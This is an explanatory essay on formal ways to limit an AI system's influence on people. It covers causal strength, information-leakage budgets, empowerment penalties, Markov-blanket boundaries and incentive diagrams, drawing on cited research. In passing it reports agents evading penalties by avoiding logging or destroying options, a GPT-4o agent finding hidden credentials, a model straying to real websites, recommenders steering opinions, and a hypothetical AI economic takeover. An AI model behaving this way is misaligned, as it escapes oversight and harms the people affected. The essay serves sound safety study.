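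### Separate routes and inherited information

A message can also affect an opinion in two opposite ways. Schamberg and colleagues discuss a well-known example in which a contraceptive pill may cause blood clots directly but also prevents pregnancies, which cause clots too. If the two effects cancel, the pill doesn't change the risk. Causal strength can't express this, because by the fifth postulate a set of arrows has non-zero strength if any arrow in it does. Schamberg and colleagues therefore define separate measures for the total effect, the direct effect and the effect through an intermediate variable. A ban needs the same distinction if, say, a message persuades some readers directly but also prompts them to look up the counterarguments.

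Another refinement separates the information a variable adds from the information it inherits. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues write each variable as a function of its direct causes and its own independent noise. The *intrinsic contribution* of the message is how much learning the message's noise reduces uncertainty about the opinion, averaged over the orders in which one could learn the noise terms. An assistant that copies the news adds no noise, so its contribution is 0 even if the reader believes every word. A ban on influence could use this measure to exempt faithful reporting, which it would otherwise forbid.

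But the exception would be too broad. An assistant that reports the exact opposite of the news every day adds no noise either, so it also contributes 0. The measure can also differ between two models that fit the same data. The contribution is ½ bit if the opinion is the XOR of the message and a hidden coin flip, but 0 if the opinion is just a coin flip, even though both models produce the same observed frequencies.

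### Cutting the link between language models

Researchers can return a language model, unlike a human reader, to the same starting state and replace one message. They can also block the model's access to the message while leaving the text in place. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of cut in *Who Convinced Whom?* to study how models change one another's answers. Three copies of a model answered a question, read each other's responses and answered again. The team tested three small open-weight models (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B) on 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety. In a control condition, the copies reconsidered their answers the same number of times without seeing the others' responses.

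The team measured influence by how much a message raised the probability of the other copy's answer relative to the model's own previous answer. They compared the message with no message or with neutral filler text, whereas causal strength compares it with a random draw from the usual messages. Their measure would therefore detect the influence of a copy that always gives the same answer, which causal strength would miss.

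Deleting parts of the messages showed that the reasoning had more influence than the bare answer. On Qwen, the answer alone multiplied the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.8, and the reasoning alone by about 3.7. Measured as logarithms, the two effects added up to the effect of the full message on Qwen, but to less than it on Llama and more than it on Gemma. On those last two models, as with the XOR reader and the three apps, testing the parts separately didn't reveal the effect of the whole.

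The label on a message also affected the ratio. When the team presented another copy's response as the model's own earlier response, without changing a word, the ratio moved toward that response by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Moving the response elsewhere in the prompt changed the ratio by about 3% at most. A diagram that records only the text of each message would omit the label as a cause.

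The influence often took effect before the model wrote any reasoning. The team interrupted models that were about to change their answers and made them choose immediately. On Qwen, 65% of the changes made after reading other copies' responses had already happened by then, compared with 22% in the control condition. The other two models differed from the control in the same direction, by a similar or smaller amount. An auditor who looked for persuasion only in the written reasoning could therefore be reading an explanation produced after the decision.

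Batra and colleagues cut the link inside the model by blocking *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its text. They compared the result with what happened when they replaced the message with filler of the same length. Blocking every attention route removed 132% of the measured influence on Llama and 117% on Gemma. A figure above 100% means that blocking moved the model further from the other copy's answer than filler did. The two cuts therefore imply different defaults, so the amount of influence depends on which cut the auditor uses.

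On Qwen, blocking attention removed only 80% of the message's influence on the answer. Eight of Qwen's 32 layers use the kind of attention the researchers could block. The other 24 carry information forward in a running internal state, which gives the message another route to the answer. An auditor whose diagram included only attention would have cut every arrow in it and still left a fifth of the influence in place.

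## Limiting an agent's bits: leakage budgets and the empowerment penalty

Some systems can't close a channel and still do their job. An election system has to publish a total that depends on secret votes, and a password checker that rejects a wrong guess reveals a little about the right one. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, uses both examples to explain why security researchers often can't insist on noninterference. *Quantitative information flow* measures leaks in bits, so that a designer can tolerate small ones. A designer could relax a ban on an AI system's influence in the same way, by giving the system a budget in bits, but this makes sense only if fewer bits mean less harm.

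### Two programs with a 64-bit secret

Let X be the secret and Y the program's output. The usual definition of leakage is the mutual information I(X;Y), which equals the output's entropy H(Y) if the program is deterministic.

Smith tries this definition on two programs that read a secret of 8k bits, with every value equally likely. An all-or-nothing program prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1. A partial program always prints the last k+1 bits. The all-or-nothing program prints 1 with probability ⅞ and each multiple of 8 with probability 2⁻⁸ᵏ, so it leaks

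H(Y) = ⅞ log₂(8/7) + ⅛ · 8k ≈ k + 0.17 bits

The partial program leaks k+1 bits. For a 64-bit secret (k = 8), that is 9 bits, slightly more than the 8.17 bits leaked by the all-or-nothing program. But anyone watching the all-or-nothing program learns the entire secret one time in eight, while the partial program always leaves 55 bits unknown, so a single guess succeeds with probability 1/2⁵⁵. The leakage figures are similar because mutual information is an average, and revealing the whole secret in one run out of eight averages out to about the same as revealing an eighth of it in every run.

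Smith's remedy starts from the attacker's chance of success. The *vulnerability* of a secret is the chance that the best single guess is right:

V(X) = max P(x)

V(X|Y) = Σ P(y) max P(x|y), summed over y

*Min-entropy* is log₂(1/V), and *min-entropy leakage* is log₂[V(X|Y) / V(X)], the number of times the leak doubles the attacker's chance. For these two programs, seeing the output multiplies that chance by the number of possible outputs, so the all-or-nothing program leaks about 61 bits and the partial program leaks 9.

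But an attacker may not want the whole secret. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, let the analyst state what the attacker wants. A *gain function* g(w,x) gives the attacker's benefit from guessing w when the secret is x. The best expected gain then takes the place of the best chance:

V_g(X) = max over w of Σ P(x) g(w,x)

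The *g-leakage* is the logarithm of this quantity after the attacker sees the output divided by its value before. Min-entropy leakage is the special case in which a correct guess gains 1 and any other guess gains 0. Other gain functions can reward a guess that is close or that gets part of the secret right.

The partial program really is worse if the attacker wants only the last nine bits, because it prints them every time. The all-or-nothing program reveals them one time in eight and otherwise leaves 448 possibilities, so the attacker's chance of guessing them is ⅛ + ⅞ · 1/448, or about 13%.

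| Program | Mutual information | Min-entropy leakage | Chance of guessing the whole secret | Chance of guessing the last nine bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 8.17 bits | 61 bits | 1 in 8 | 13% |
| Partial | 9 bits | 9 bits | 1 in 2⁵⁵ | 100% |

Even after the gain function is chosen, leakage can be measured as either the ratio or the difference between an attacker's expected gain before and after the leak. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues distinguish these measures in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*. A leak that raises an attacker's chance of success from one in a billion to one in a million is about 10 bits when measured as a ratio, but almost nothing as a difference.

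### What a small budget buys

Even a small budget in bits can allow a lot of influence when the protected variable is an opinion. The reader's view of the tax, for or against, holds at most 1 bit, so a cap of 1 bit a day forbids nothing. Suppose that the opinion matches the message equally often whichever message the assistant sends. A cap of 0.1 bits then allows a match 68% of the time, and a cap of 0.01 bits allows 56%. An assistant that sends everyone the same message could therefore turn an evenly divided readership into a 56% majority while staying within a cap of 0.01 bits per reader.

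An agent also differs from the secret in Smith's setting because it chooses its actions, while the secret is random. If the all-or-nothing program were a filter between an agent and a machine the agent must not control, the agent could pick an instruction divisible by 8 and get it through in full every time. The relevant quantity is then channel capacity, which measures potential influence. Here it is 61 bits, the same as the min-entropy leakage.

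### The proposal to penalise empowerment

*Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is the capacity of the channel from an agent's next n actions to the state of the world after them:

E(s) = max I(A₁…Aₙ ; state after n steps), starting from state s

The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. In a deterministic world, E is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in exactly n steps. An agent locked in a small room has low empowerment, and would have more if it had a key.

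Researchers usually reward empowerment because it makes agents explore. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, suggested penalising it. They would prefer a cleaning robot to leave its water bucket outside a room of delicate electronics, even if it didn't plan to use the water there. A penalty on actual damage wouldn't discourage the robot from bringing the bucket in, but a penalty on empowerment might, because the bucket adds to what the robot could do.

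They also explained that the idea "would not quite work" as written, because empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control its surroundings, not how much its actions matter. An agent that can either press or not press a button that cuts the power to a million homes has two options, and so at most 1 bit of empowerment. A robot that can set each of ten coins on a table to heads or tails has 10 bits.

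Conversely, if someone is writing down everything the agent does, each sequence of actions leaves different notes and so a different state of the world. The agent then has maximum empowerment even if it affects nothing else. This seems worse than a false alarm, because a penalised agent could reduce its penalty by avoiding anyone who logs its actions.

The penalty can also reward destruction. If a robot's only choice is whether to break a vase, it has 1 bit of empowerment while the vase is intact and 0 bits once the vase is broken, so breaking the vase removes the penalty.

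### Horizons and conveyor belts

Someone must also choose n, the number of steps to look ahead. Turner and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, object that this choice is arbitrary and can determine the answer. Suppose an agent in a hall can step into the left or the right room, must return to the hall on the next step, and then chooses again. Its empowerment is 1 bit when n is odd, because it can end up in either room, and 0 bits when n is even, because it always ends up in the hall. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because the value keeps alternating instead of converging.

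Turner and colleagues also show that empowerment can be equal at every horizon in two worlds that give an agent different amounts of control. For example, suppose an agent goes left or right twice in a row. In one world the first choice fixes the second, and in the other the agent makes each choice freely. After either step the agent can be in one of two places, so empowerment is 1 bit in both worlds, but the first world has two possible paths and the second has four. Turner and colleagues suggest measuring capacity over whole paths, which would distinguish the two worlds. Someone would still have to decide where the path ends, and that decision matters a good deal when measuring influence on a reader's opinion, which may form over months.

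A penalty on empowerment rewards destroying options, but rewarding empowerment instead, or penalising only its loss, creates a different problem. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a small simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent only has to walk to a goal square. But once the customer eats the sushi, no state with uneaten sushi is reachable, so an agent rewarded for preserving options has a reason to take the dish off the belt. The paper calls this *interference*. In its tests, agents did this under two penalties that compared the world with its starting state. Rewarding empowerment would create the same incentive.

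Penalising only a loss of empowerment relative to what would have happened anyway fails differently. Empowerment depends on how many states the agent can reach, not on which ones. If the agent takes the sushi off the belt and sends a vase to be destroyed in its place, it loses one set of options but keeps another, so its empowerment may not change.

Krakovna and colleagues' own penalty measures how much harder each individual state is to reach after the agent's action than if the agent had done nothing at that step, and averages this over all states. In the restaurant, agents with this penalty left the sushi alone. The penalty does not measure information, and its exact form is practical only in very small worlds.

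### Estimates for language-model agents

Empowerment may still be useful as a measurement. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimate it from logs of agents that read and write text. They use *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between an agent's action and a later state under the agent's actual behaviour, rather than the maximum over possible behaviours. They train a network to recognise which later text follows from the present text, with and without the action as input. The estimate is the average improvement from including the action. In two small games where the true values can be calculated directly, the estimates ranked states similarly (rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94).

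They then tested four models on simulated websites. On three of the four kinds of site, agents with higher empowerment estimates also did better at their tasks. In another test, they removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site and hid the username and password on another page. GPT-4o found them and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative value is an approximation error.) The estimator was given no information that logging in mattered, so this is probably the best evidence that empowerment could help an auditor find moments when an agent gains access.

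Empowerment scores didn't always track ability. In a simulated shop's customer service, where every model did badly, the smaller models scored higher because they invented varied invalid commands and received varied error messages. This resembles the objection about written notes, since an error message also records what the agent did without giving it any useful control. On the simulated Reddit, one model scored high partly because it left for real websites in 40% of its runs. Song and colleagues treat this score as an inflated measure of ability, but an auditor would want to know about those visits. They also state that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs, so it can't be used as it stands to protect a reader's opinion.

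### Helping one person at another's expense

Other researchers measure the human's empowerment and train an assistant to raise it. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied how assisting one person affects others nearby. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to raise the user's effective empowerment three steps ahead or to infer the user's goal and help with it. A bystander counted as disempowered if their empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of random layouts in which the bystander was disempowered, out of 100 layouts per row.

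| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts, the assistant occupied the bystander's goal. In another, the bystander started behind a box in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because doing so would not have helped the user. A cap on the assistant's influence would not help this bystander, because the assistant did harm by leaving the box in place.

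Adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But it also reduced the user's reward, and Yang and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth for how much weight each person should get.

Even for a single person, more bits of empowerment do not always mean more help. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two assistants for a person who has one of four goals and three steps to reach it. One assistant blocks all four goals and offers a board of seven useless switches. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes eight options, so empowerment is 3 · log₂ 8 = 9 bits.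 The other assistant freezes the switches and lets the person reach any one goal at any of the three steps, or reach none. That makes 13 possible paths, so empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits. An assistant trained to maximise the person's empowerment would therefore offer the switches and block the goals.

Including the person's goal doesn't help if the measure is still mutual information. In another of their examples, a person with two possible goals reaches the intended one 90% of the time, and the goal and the outcome share 0.9 bits. If someone rewires the controls so that each goal produces the other's outcome, the person never succeeds, but the mutual information is still 0.9 bits. Swapping the outcomes' labels doesn't change mutual information, so no formula built from it alone can distinguish help from sabotage.

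### Weighting bits by harm

Gain functions suggest an answer to several of these objections. Let h(s) be the harm in state s, and replace the agent's bits with the most harm it could add:

max over a of E[h | do(a)] − E[h | do(default)]

Here a is a plan of action and E is the expected value. The penalty now includes a million homes for the button and is zero for the written notes. If a vase replaces the sushi, the penalty is the vase's value. The customer's meal adds no penalty, provided that h treats it as harmless.

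Whether breaking the vase beside the robot lowers later penalties depends on the default used for comparison. If the default is to do nothing from now on, a vase that is already broken stays broken under every plan, so breaking it lowers all later penalties. If the default is a world in which the robot never acted, the broken vase keeps counting as harm, and breaking it doesn't lower them. The designer still has to choose the horizon in either case.

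The drawback is that the designer must specify the function h, and a harm function for the whole environment amounts to a list of every possible disruption. Amodei and colleagues turned to general measures because nobody can write such a list, even though a designer who has thought of the vase can simply penalise breaking it.

Researchers have tried to avoid writing a harm function. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) takes the worst case over everything an attacker might want to guess. That is sensible for secrets, but doing the same for influence would count the written notes again, because some harm function treats them as a catastrophe. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue a set of other goals, and found that even randomly generated goals made agents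 cautious in small simulated worlds. But random goals give no reason to protect a vote more than a taste in soup. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights for states from human feedback, so people still supply the values, case by case.

Work on human power runs into the same difficulty. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) replaces channel capacity with a measure of how reliably a person could attain each of a set of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham use a model of how people behave to calculate this measure, and combine it across people according to explicit principles of fairness. It ranks the helpful assistant above the board of switches, but the result depends on which goals are in the set. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who build on the measure, warn that a robot maximising such a measure can game the choice of goals.

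A ban is much easier to specify when it names what it protects. If an assistant must not influence the reader's opinion about the tax, h can depend on that opinion alone and ignore vases and power stations. Someone still has to decide how large a shift is acceptable, but they can express the limit as the share of readers who change their minds, which is easier to judge than a hundredth of a bit.

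## A person's boundary defined by mutual information

A ban that protects a whole person, and not just one opinion, again requires somebody to list everything about the person that matters. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Andrew Critch (2022) tries to avoid this list by using conditional mutual information to define where a living system ends and the rest of the world begins. A rule could then protect whatever is inside. His examples of boundaries include a cell membrane, a fence around a yard and a national border.

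### Markov blankets

Critch's definition builds on the *Markov blanket*, a term from Judea Pearl's work on causal diagrams. A set of variables B is a Markov blanket between an inside and an outside if

I(inside ; outside | B) = 0

Anyone who knows B then learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. If the assistant's message copies the news and the reader's opinion copies the message, the message is a blanket between the news and the opinion.

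In a causal diagram, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The example of the contrary reader shows why the last group is needed. Someone who knows both this reader's opinion and the news can work out the message, so a blanket around the message has to include both.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston made Markov blankets central to a theory of living things called the free energy principle. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg et al., 2022) objects that this literature confuses a tool for statistical inference with a physical boundary between an agent and its environment. Critch found Friston's writing hard to follow on what counts as a decision or an action, and built his own version from Pearl's diagrams.

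### Four parts of the world

Critch splits the complete state of the world at each moment into four parts:

- V, the *viscera*, is the interior of the living system.
- A, the *active boundary*, is the part of the boundary that the interior mainly controls, such as a person's speech and movements.
- P, the *passive boundary*, is the part that the environment mainly controls, such as what reaches a person's eyes and ears.
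- E, the *environment*, is everything else.

From the reader's side, the assistant is therefore part of E, its message on the screen reaches the reader through P, and the reader's opinion is part of V. A and V no longer stand for the assistant's message and the reader's opinion.

Scott Garrabrant, whose work on agents Critch draws on, doubted that a boundary divides neatly into A and P, because the interior and the environment might both control some part of it, or neither might. Critch responded by assigning each feature to whichever side controls it more.

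With a perfect boundary, the environment affects the interior only through P, and the interior affects the environment only through A. Critch measures departures from this with two quantities:

Infiltration = aggregate over t of I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Exfiltration = aggregate over t of I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

Infiltration is the information the environment adds to a prediction of the system's next state and action, for someone who already knows the system's present state, actions and perceptions. It has the same form as conditional transfer entropy from E to the pair (V,A), given P, with one step of history. Exfiltration is the same measure in the other direction.

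In a small example, the environment (E) and a reader's perception (P), opinion (V) and speech (A) are each a single bit. The environment is a new coin flip every day, the reader perceives it a day later (Pₜ₊₁ = Eₜ), and the reader says today what they thought yesterday (Aₜ₊₁ = Vₜ). With the boundary intact, the reader's next opinion copies what they perceive today (Vₜ₊₁ = Pₜ). Someone who knows today's V, A and P can work out tomorrow's opinion and speech, so E adds no information about them and infiltration is 0.

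Now suppose an implant sets the opinion directly from the environment (Vₜ₊₁ = Eₜ). Today's environment is a coin flip that can't be predicted from V, A and P, so knowing those three leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about tomorrow's opinion. Adding E removes that uncertainty, so infiltration is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Information leaks the other way if a brain scanner posts the reader's thoughts in public, so that tomorrow's environment copies today's opinion (Eₜ₊₁ = Vₜ) instead of being a coin flip. Exfiltration is then 1 bit if all four bits start as separate coin flips.

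| What happens to the reader | Infiltration | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|
| The opinion copies what the reader perceives | 0 | 0 |
| An implant copies the environment into the opinion | 1 bit | 0 |
| A scanner copies the opinion into the environment | 0 | 1 bit |

Critch leaves open whether to aggregate over time by an average, a discounted average or a maximum. If the implant works on only one scheduled day in a thousand, the maximum is still 1 bit but the average is 0.001 bits. An average would therefore hide a day of complete control, much as averaged leakage hid Smith's all-or-nothing program.

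### Crossing a boundary without violating it

A rock could also have a low infiltration score. Critch therefore adds that a living system makes decisions that keep it going as the kind of decision-maker it is. He represents this with a *decision rule*, r, which takes the present values of V, A and P, but not E, and gives probabilities for the next V and A. The rule's *description error* measures how badly it predicts the real system, for example as the average relative entropy between the true probabilities and the rule's. A low error means only that r accurately describes what the system does, not that the system decides well.

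Critch points out that if some rule describes the system perfectly, infiltration must be zero. With relative entropy as the measure, a short calculation gives a more exact relation:

error of r = infiltration at that step + average D(best ‖ r)

Here "best" means the prediction made from V, A and P with full knowledge of how the system works. No choice of rule can reduce the first term. The second term is the extra error from using r instead of the best rule that ignores the environment.

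Critch also uses the decision rule to distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. He imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Bailey's decision rule keeps operating and leads Bailey to open up, Alex has crossed Bailey's boundary but has not violated it. Measuring infiltration alone would not distinguish the two, since DNA gets in either way.

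### A specification for safe AI

Chris Lakin (2023), in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, defined a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. Lakin hypothesized that most active harm by AI, from murder to mind control, amounts to forcing a way through the separation between people and their environment. Lakin accepts that this separation is imperfect, since viruses get in and brain waves get out, but people try to limit such leakage.

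One attraction of this approach is that nobody would have to settle what people value. Lakin (2024) stresses in *Agent membranes and causal distance* that boundaries need not depend on preferences. Critch speculates that very different living systems could agree to respect boundaries because mutual information and causation mean the same to all of them.

The most ambitious use of the idea is in a safety plan by David Dalrymple (davidad). According to Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), Dalrymple would isolate very capable AI systems and release only those plans for limited tasks that provably meet a set of safety criteria. He conjectured that people could find a set of understandable features of the future that, if all kept near zero, would make human survival very likely. He proposed to express most of these features as violations of Markov blankets. According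 to a summary of the plan in the compilation, such criteria could forbid violence and pandemics but would not make an AI cure cancer, because cancer grows inside a person's blanket.

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (davidad and Lakin, 2024), davidad said he wanted to formalise rules against doing harm and disrespecting autonomy. He agreed that boundaries would not be enough for safety, and that clean air and water, for example, would need their own rules. He also raised the case of a patient who consents to surgery, which an AI that protected every boundary would block. He hoped Critch would work out "boundary protocols" for consent, but did not yet see how to fill in the mathematics.

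A commenter on Lakin's compilation described a harm that crosses no boundary, in which an AI takes over the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive. Lakin replied that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft, but was unsure whether this was enough. It probably isn't, because neither infiltration nor exfiltration is defined in terms of promises. The assistant that left a bystander trapped behind a box also did harm without crossing a boundary.

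### A grasshopper that might jump either way

Whoever enforces such a rule must first find the boundary. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, argued in 2023 that Markov blankets can't locate the boundary of anything that moves, and credited the argument to Sam Eisenstat. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, a summary that Lakin wrote and Demski commented on, gives the example of a grasshopper that may jump left or right depending on what it senses. The diagram's variables are the physical properties of small regions of space and time, and a blanket is a fixed set of these variables. A blanket that encloses both possible landing places also encloses empty air, while one that encloses neither misses the grasshopper after it jumps.

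Waiting to see which way the grasshopper went would not help either. Demski pointed out that once someone knows the value of every variable, no variable can provide new information about another, so all of them are trivially independent and any set of them is a blanket.

John Wentworth, another researcher, replied that the first argument only rules out blankets made from fixed points in a diagram. A blanket can be any variable that makes the inside and outside independent, such as the light falling on the grasshopper's surface, wherever that surface happens to be. Demski agreed and added a note saying that his argument had unnecessarily assumed the blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. But he still sees a problem with dropping that assumption, because Critch wants to talk about a system's inputs and outputs. These are causal ideas, and they may be hard to recover from variables that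 don't correspond to anything in a causal diagram.

Critch's formulas already allow a moving boundary, because V, A, P and E are functions of the whole state of the world and can pick out different places at different times. The formulas also avoid the objection about full knowledge, because they take mutual information over a probability distribution of world histories. The grasshopper jumps left in some histories and right in others, so the mutual information measures uncertainty before anyone knows which history is real.

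Somebody still has to choose that distribution. In the implant example, suppose the environment's bit changes on only one day in a hundred. Yesterday's value, which the reader has already perceived, then predicts today's almost perfectly, and infiltration falls from 1 bit to 0.08 bits, although the implant controls the reader as completely as before. If the environment never changed, infiltration would be 0, just as causal strength is 0 for an assistant that always sends the same message. A distribution with too little variety can therefore make almost any boundary look good.

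### Boundaries in simulations

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) shows that an algorithm can follow a moving boundary. The algorithm labels every element of a system as object, boundary or environment, and the labels can change over time. In the most common result on a simulated burning fuse, it labelled the flame as the object and moved the boundary along the fuse with the flame.

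The same algorithm found more than one way to divide Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a row of hanging balls passes a knock from one end to the other. In the most common solution, the swinging balls were the object and the still ones were the environment. In the next most common, the still balls were the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. Beck and Ramstead conclude that a blanket is just one of the possible ways to divide a system, and they prefer the division that gives the simplest overall description. The simplest description of a crowd might not put a boundary around each person.

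Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025) describes a program that uses a test closer to Critch's one-step condition. The program groups variables that share a lot of information, then tests whether each group's interior and its environment are independent at the next step, given the group's present state, allowing up to a small amount ε of mutual information. On simulated agents with simple programs, it merged agents that interacted, shared resources or behaved identically, and it needed many samples to classify variables that rarely change. Zarncke says the method can't yet find agents in real-world data, and that nobody can look inside humans for the variables it needs. The merging is a problem for a ban on influence, because such a program might treat a reader and an assistant who talk every day as one agent.

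In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) measured how well a plausible boundary separates inside from outside in simulated chemical spots that grow, divide, compete and die. The inside was one chemical's average concentration in a spot's core, and the outside was its average concentration in a ring around the spot. Over 96,315 observations of spots, the two shared about 0.075 nats of mutual information.

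Pearson then conditioned on the flow of chemicals across the spot's edge, which seems a natural choice of boundary. The shared information rose to 0.130 nats. The flow depends on the difference in concentration between the two sides, so for a given flow, a higher concentration inside implies a higher one outside. The same effect appeared in the contrary reader's XOR, where learning the opinion made the message and the news dependent. Conditioning on the concentrations at the edge lowered the shared information, but only to 0.061 nats.

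A thicker boundary worked much better. When Pearson conditioned on the flow and on a band of the surrounding chemicals about as wide as a spot's radius, the dependence between the core and everything beyond the band almost disappeared. But the same happened around discs of the same size where there was no spot, even with a thinner band. Pearson's explanation is that this happens around any region when influences spread only between neighbouring places.

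None of these projects calculated infiltration or exfiltration as Critch defined them. Pearson compared the inside and outside at a single instant, while Critch's formulas concern the next step. Beck and Ramstead note that a system can have a blanket in its step-by-step dynamics without having one in its long-run statistics. Pearson also had to reduce each side to a single average, partly because estimates of mutual information get much worse as the number of variables grows, and Critch's variables include everything in the world.

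### Influence through the senses

Even if someone could find a person's boundary and measure infiltration across it exactly, the first row of the table above would still be a problem. The reader in that row adopts every perception as an opinion, and the environment determines every perception, so whoever controls the environment controls the reader's opinions two days later. Infiltration is nevertheless 0 because the formula conditions on P, so an assistant that sent this reader propaganda every morning would pass the audit.

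Like Rushby's policy for the encryption device, the formula restricts only the route that an influence takes. This is reasonable for an encryption unit that somebody has inspected. But an assistant reaches a person through their eyes and ears, which don't filter anything as reliably. A commenter on Lakin's 2023 post made this objection, writing that being assured "you can only get hijacked through the attack surface" doesn't help very much. The commenter also thought that a person facing a superintelligent environment might have to take in no information at all for a very long time.

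The verdict also depends on the length of a time step. With steps of two days, the same newspaper reader has an infiltration of 1 bit, because the opinion in two days' time copies today's environment and nothing in today's V, A or P predicts it. With very short steps, even a bullet is first in the air, then in the skin and only then in the body, so if that patch of skin belongs to P, infiltration is 0 at every step. Critch mentions that one could add a parameter for step length but doesn't think it crucial, though it seems to be for this purpose. davidad calls the single global clock in the present definition inadequate and would prefer to record only which events can affect which others.

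The decision rule r can detect a change that infiltration misses. Suppose r describes a reader who adopts the day's message nine times out of ten, and a campaign of flattery makes this person adopt it every time. Infiltration stays at 0, but the error of the old rule rises from 0 to log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits. The rule would also stop fitting someone who had been shot, so it could detect the shooting too.

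But the rule reacts to any change in how the reader decides, good or bad. If the reader takes a course in statistics and then adopts only half the messages, the error rises to 0.74 bits, about five times as much as for the flattery. A more detailed rule wouldn't help. V contains everything inside the reader's head, so a complete rule would include how trust responds to flattery and would describe the manipulated reader without error. Whoever picks the rule therefore decides which changes of mind count as normal for that person.

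Consent has the same weakness. If an assistant talks a reader into an implant, the reader's own decision rule was operating when they agreed, so by the test for Alex and Bailey, the implant crosses the boundary without violating it.

Critch clearly doesn't want to permit this. In a later post, quoted in Lakin's compilation, he asks that an AI not interfere with people's decisions to correct it by "messing with the human's perceptions, actions, or viscera" in a way that reduces their autonomy. That covers propaganda, but it relies on the word "autonomy", for which the formulas have no term. An inspector would need a separate test to tell a message that informs the reader from one that manipulates.

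## A recommender that must not aim at its users' preferences

A recommender that picks posts for people will probably change some of their opinions whatever it does, so a rule against all influence would shut it down. A weaker rule would forbid it to choose posts because of how they will change a user's opinions, but would allow changes that happen along the way. To test for this, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, ask whether changing the user's opinions would help the system earn more reward. An inspector can often work this out from the system's design, without knowing its motives.

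### An incentive as a path through a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* is a causal diagram that includes *decisions*, variables whose values the agent chooses, and *utilities*, variables whose total the agent tries to maximize. For a recommender, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is the number of clicks. Arrows run from the posts directly to the clicks, from the posts to the user's later opinions, and from those opinions to the clicks.

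Let Z be the opinions, U the utility, and Zₐ the opinions the user would have if the agent had taken some other action a. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on Z if, for every optimal way of acting, some a gives

E[U with Z replaced by Zₐ] ≠ E[U]

The agent's real action stays the same here, and only its effect through Z changes. (Both averages take as given whatever the agent observes before acting.)

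A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), which critiques this approach, gives this example. A site arranges five posts in a sequence, each linking to the next, and the user leaves at the first link that doesn't appeal. The user clicks a link to a cat post half the time and a link to a panda post 40% of the time. But reading one panda post turns the user into an enthusiast who clicks every later panda link.

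Five cat posts therefore get ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … ≈ 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda posts get 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the best plan is to show pandas. If the user saw the panda posts but had the opinions that cat posts would have produced, the average would fall to 0.4 + 0.4² + … ≈ 0.66. Since 0.66 differs from 2, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion of pandas.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through Z, to a utility. If there is no such path, either the action can't change Z or Z can't change the utility, so replacing Z makes no difference. If there is one, it is always possible to choose parameters that create an incentive, for example by letting each variable on the path copy the one before. An inspector can use the diagram to clear a design without knowing any probabilities.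 But a path shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is.

The definition covers only variables that the agent can affect. The 2019 paper with the share-price predictor used a broader definition. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that, under that broader definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately.

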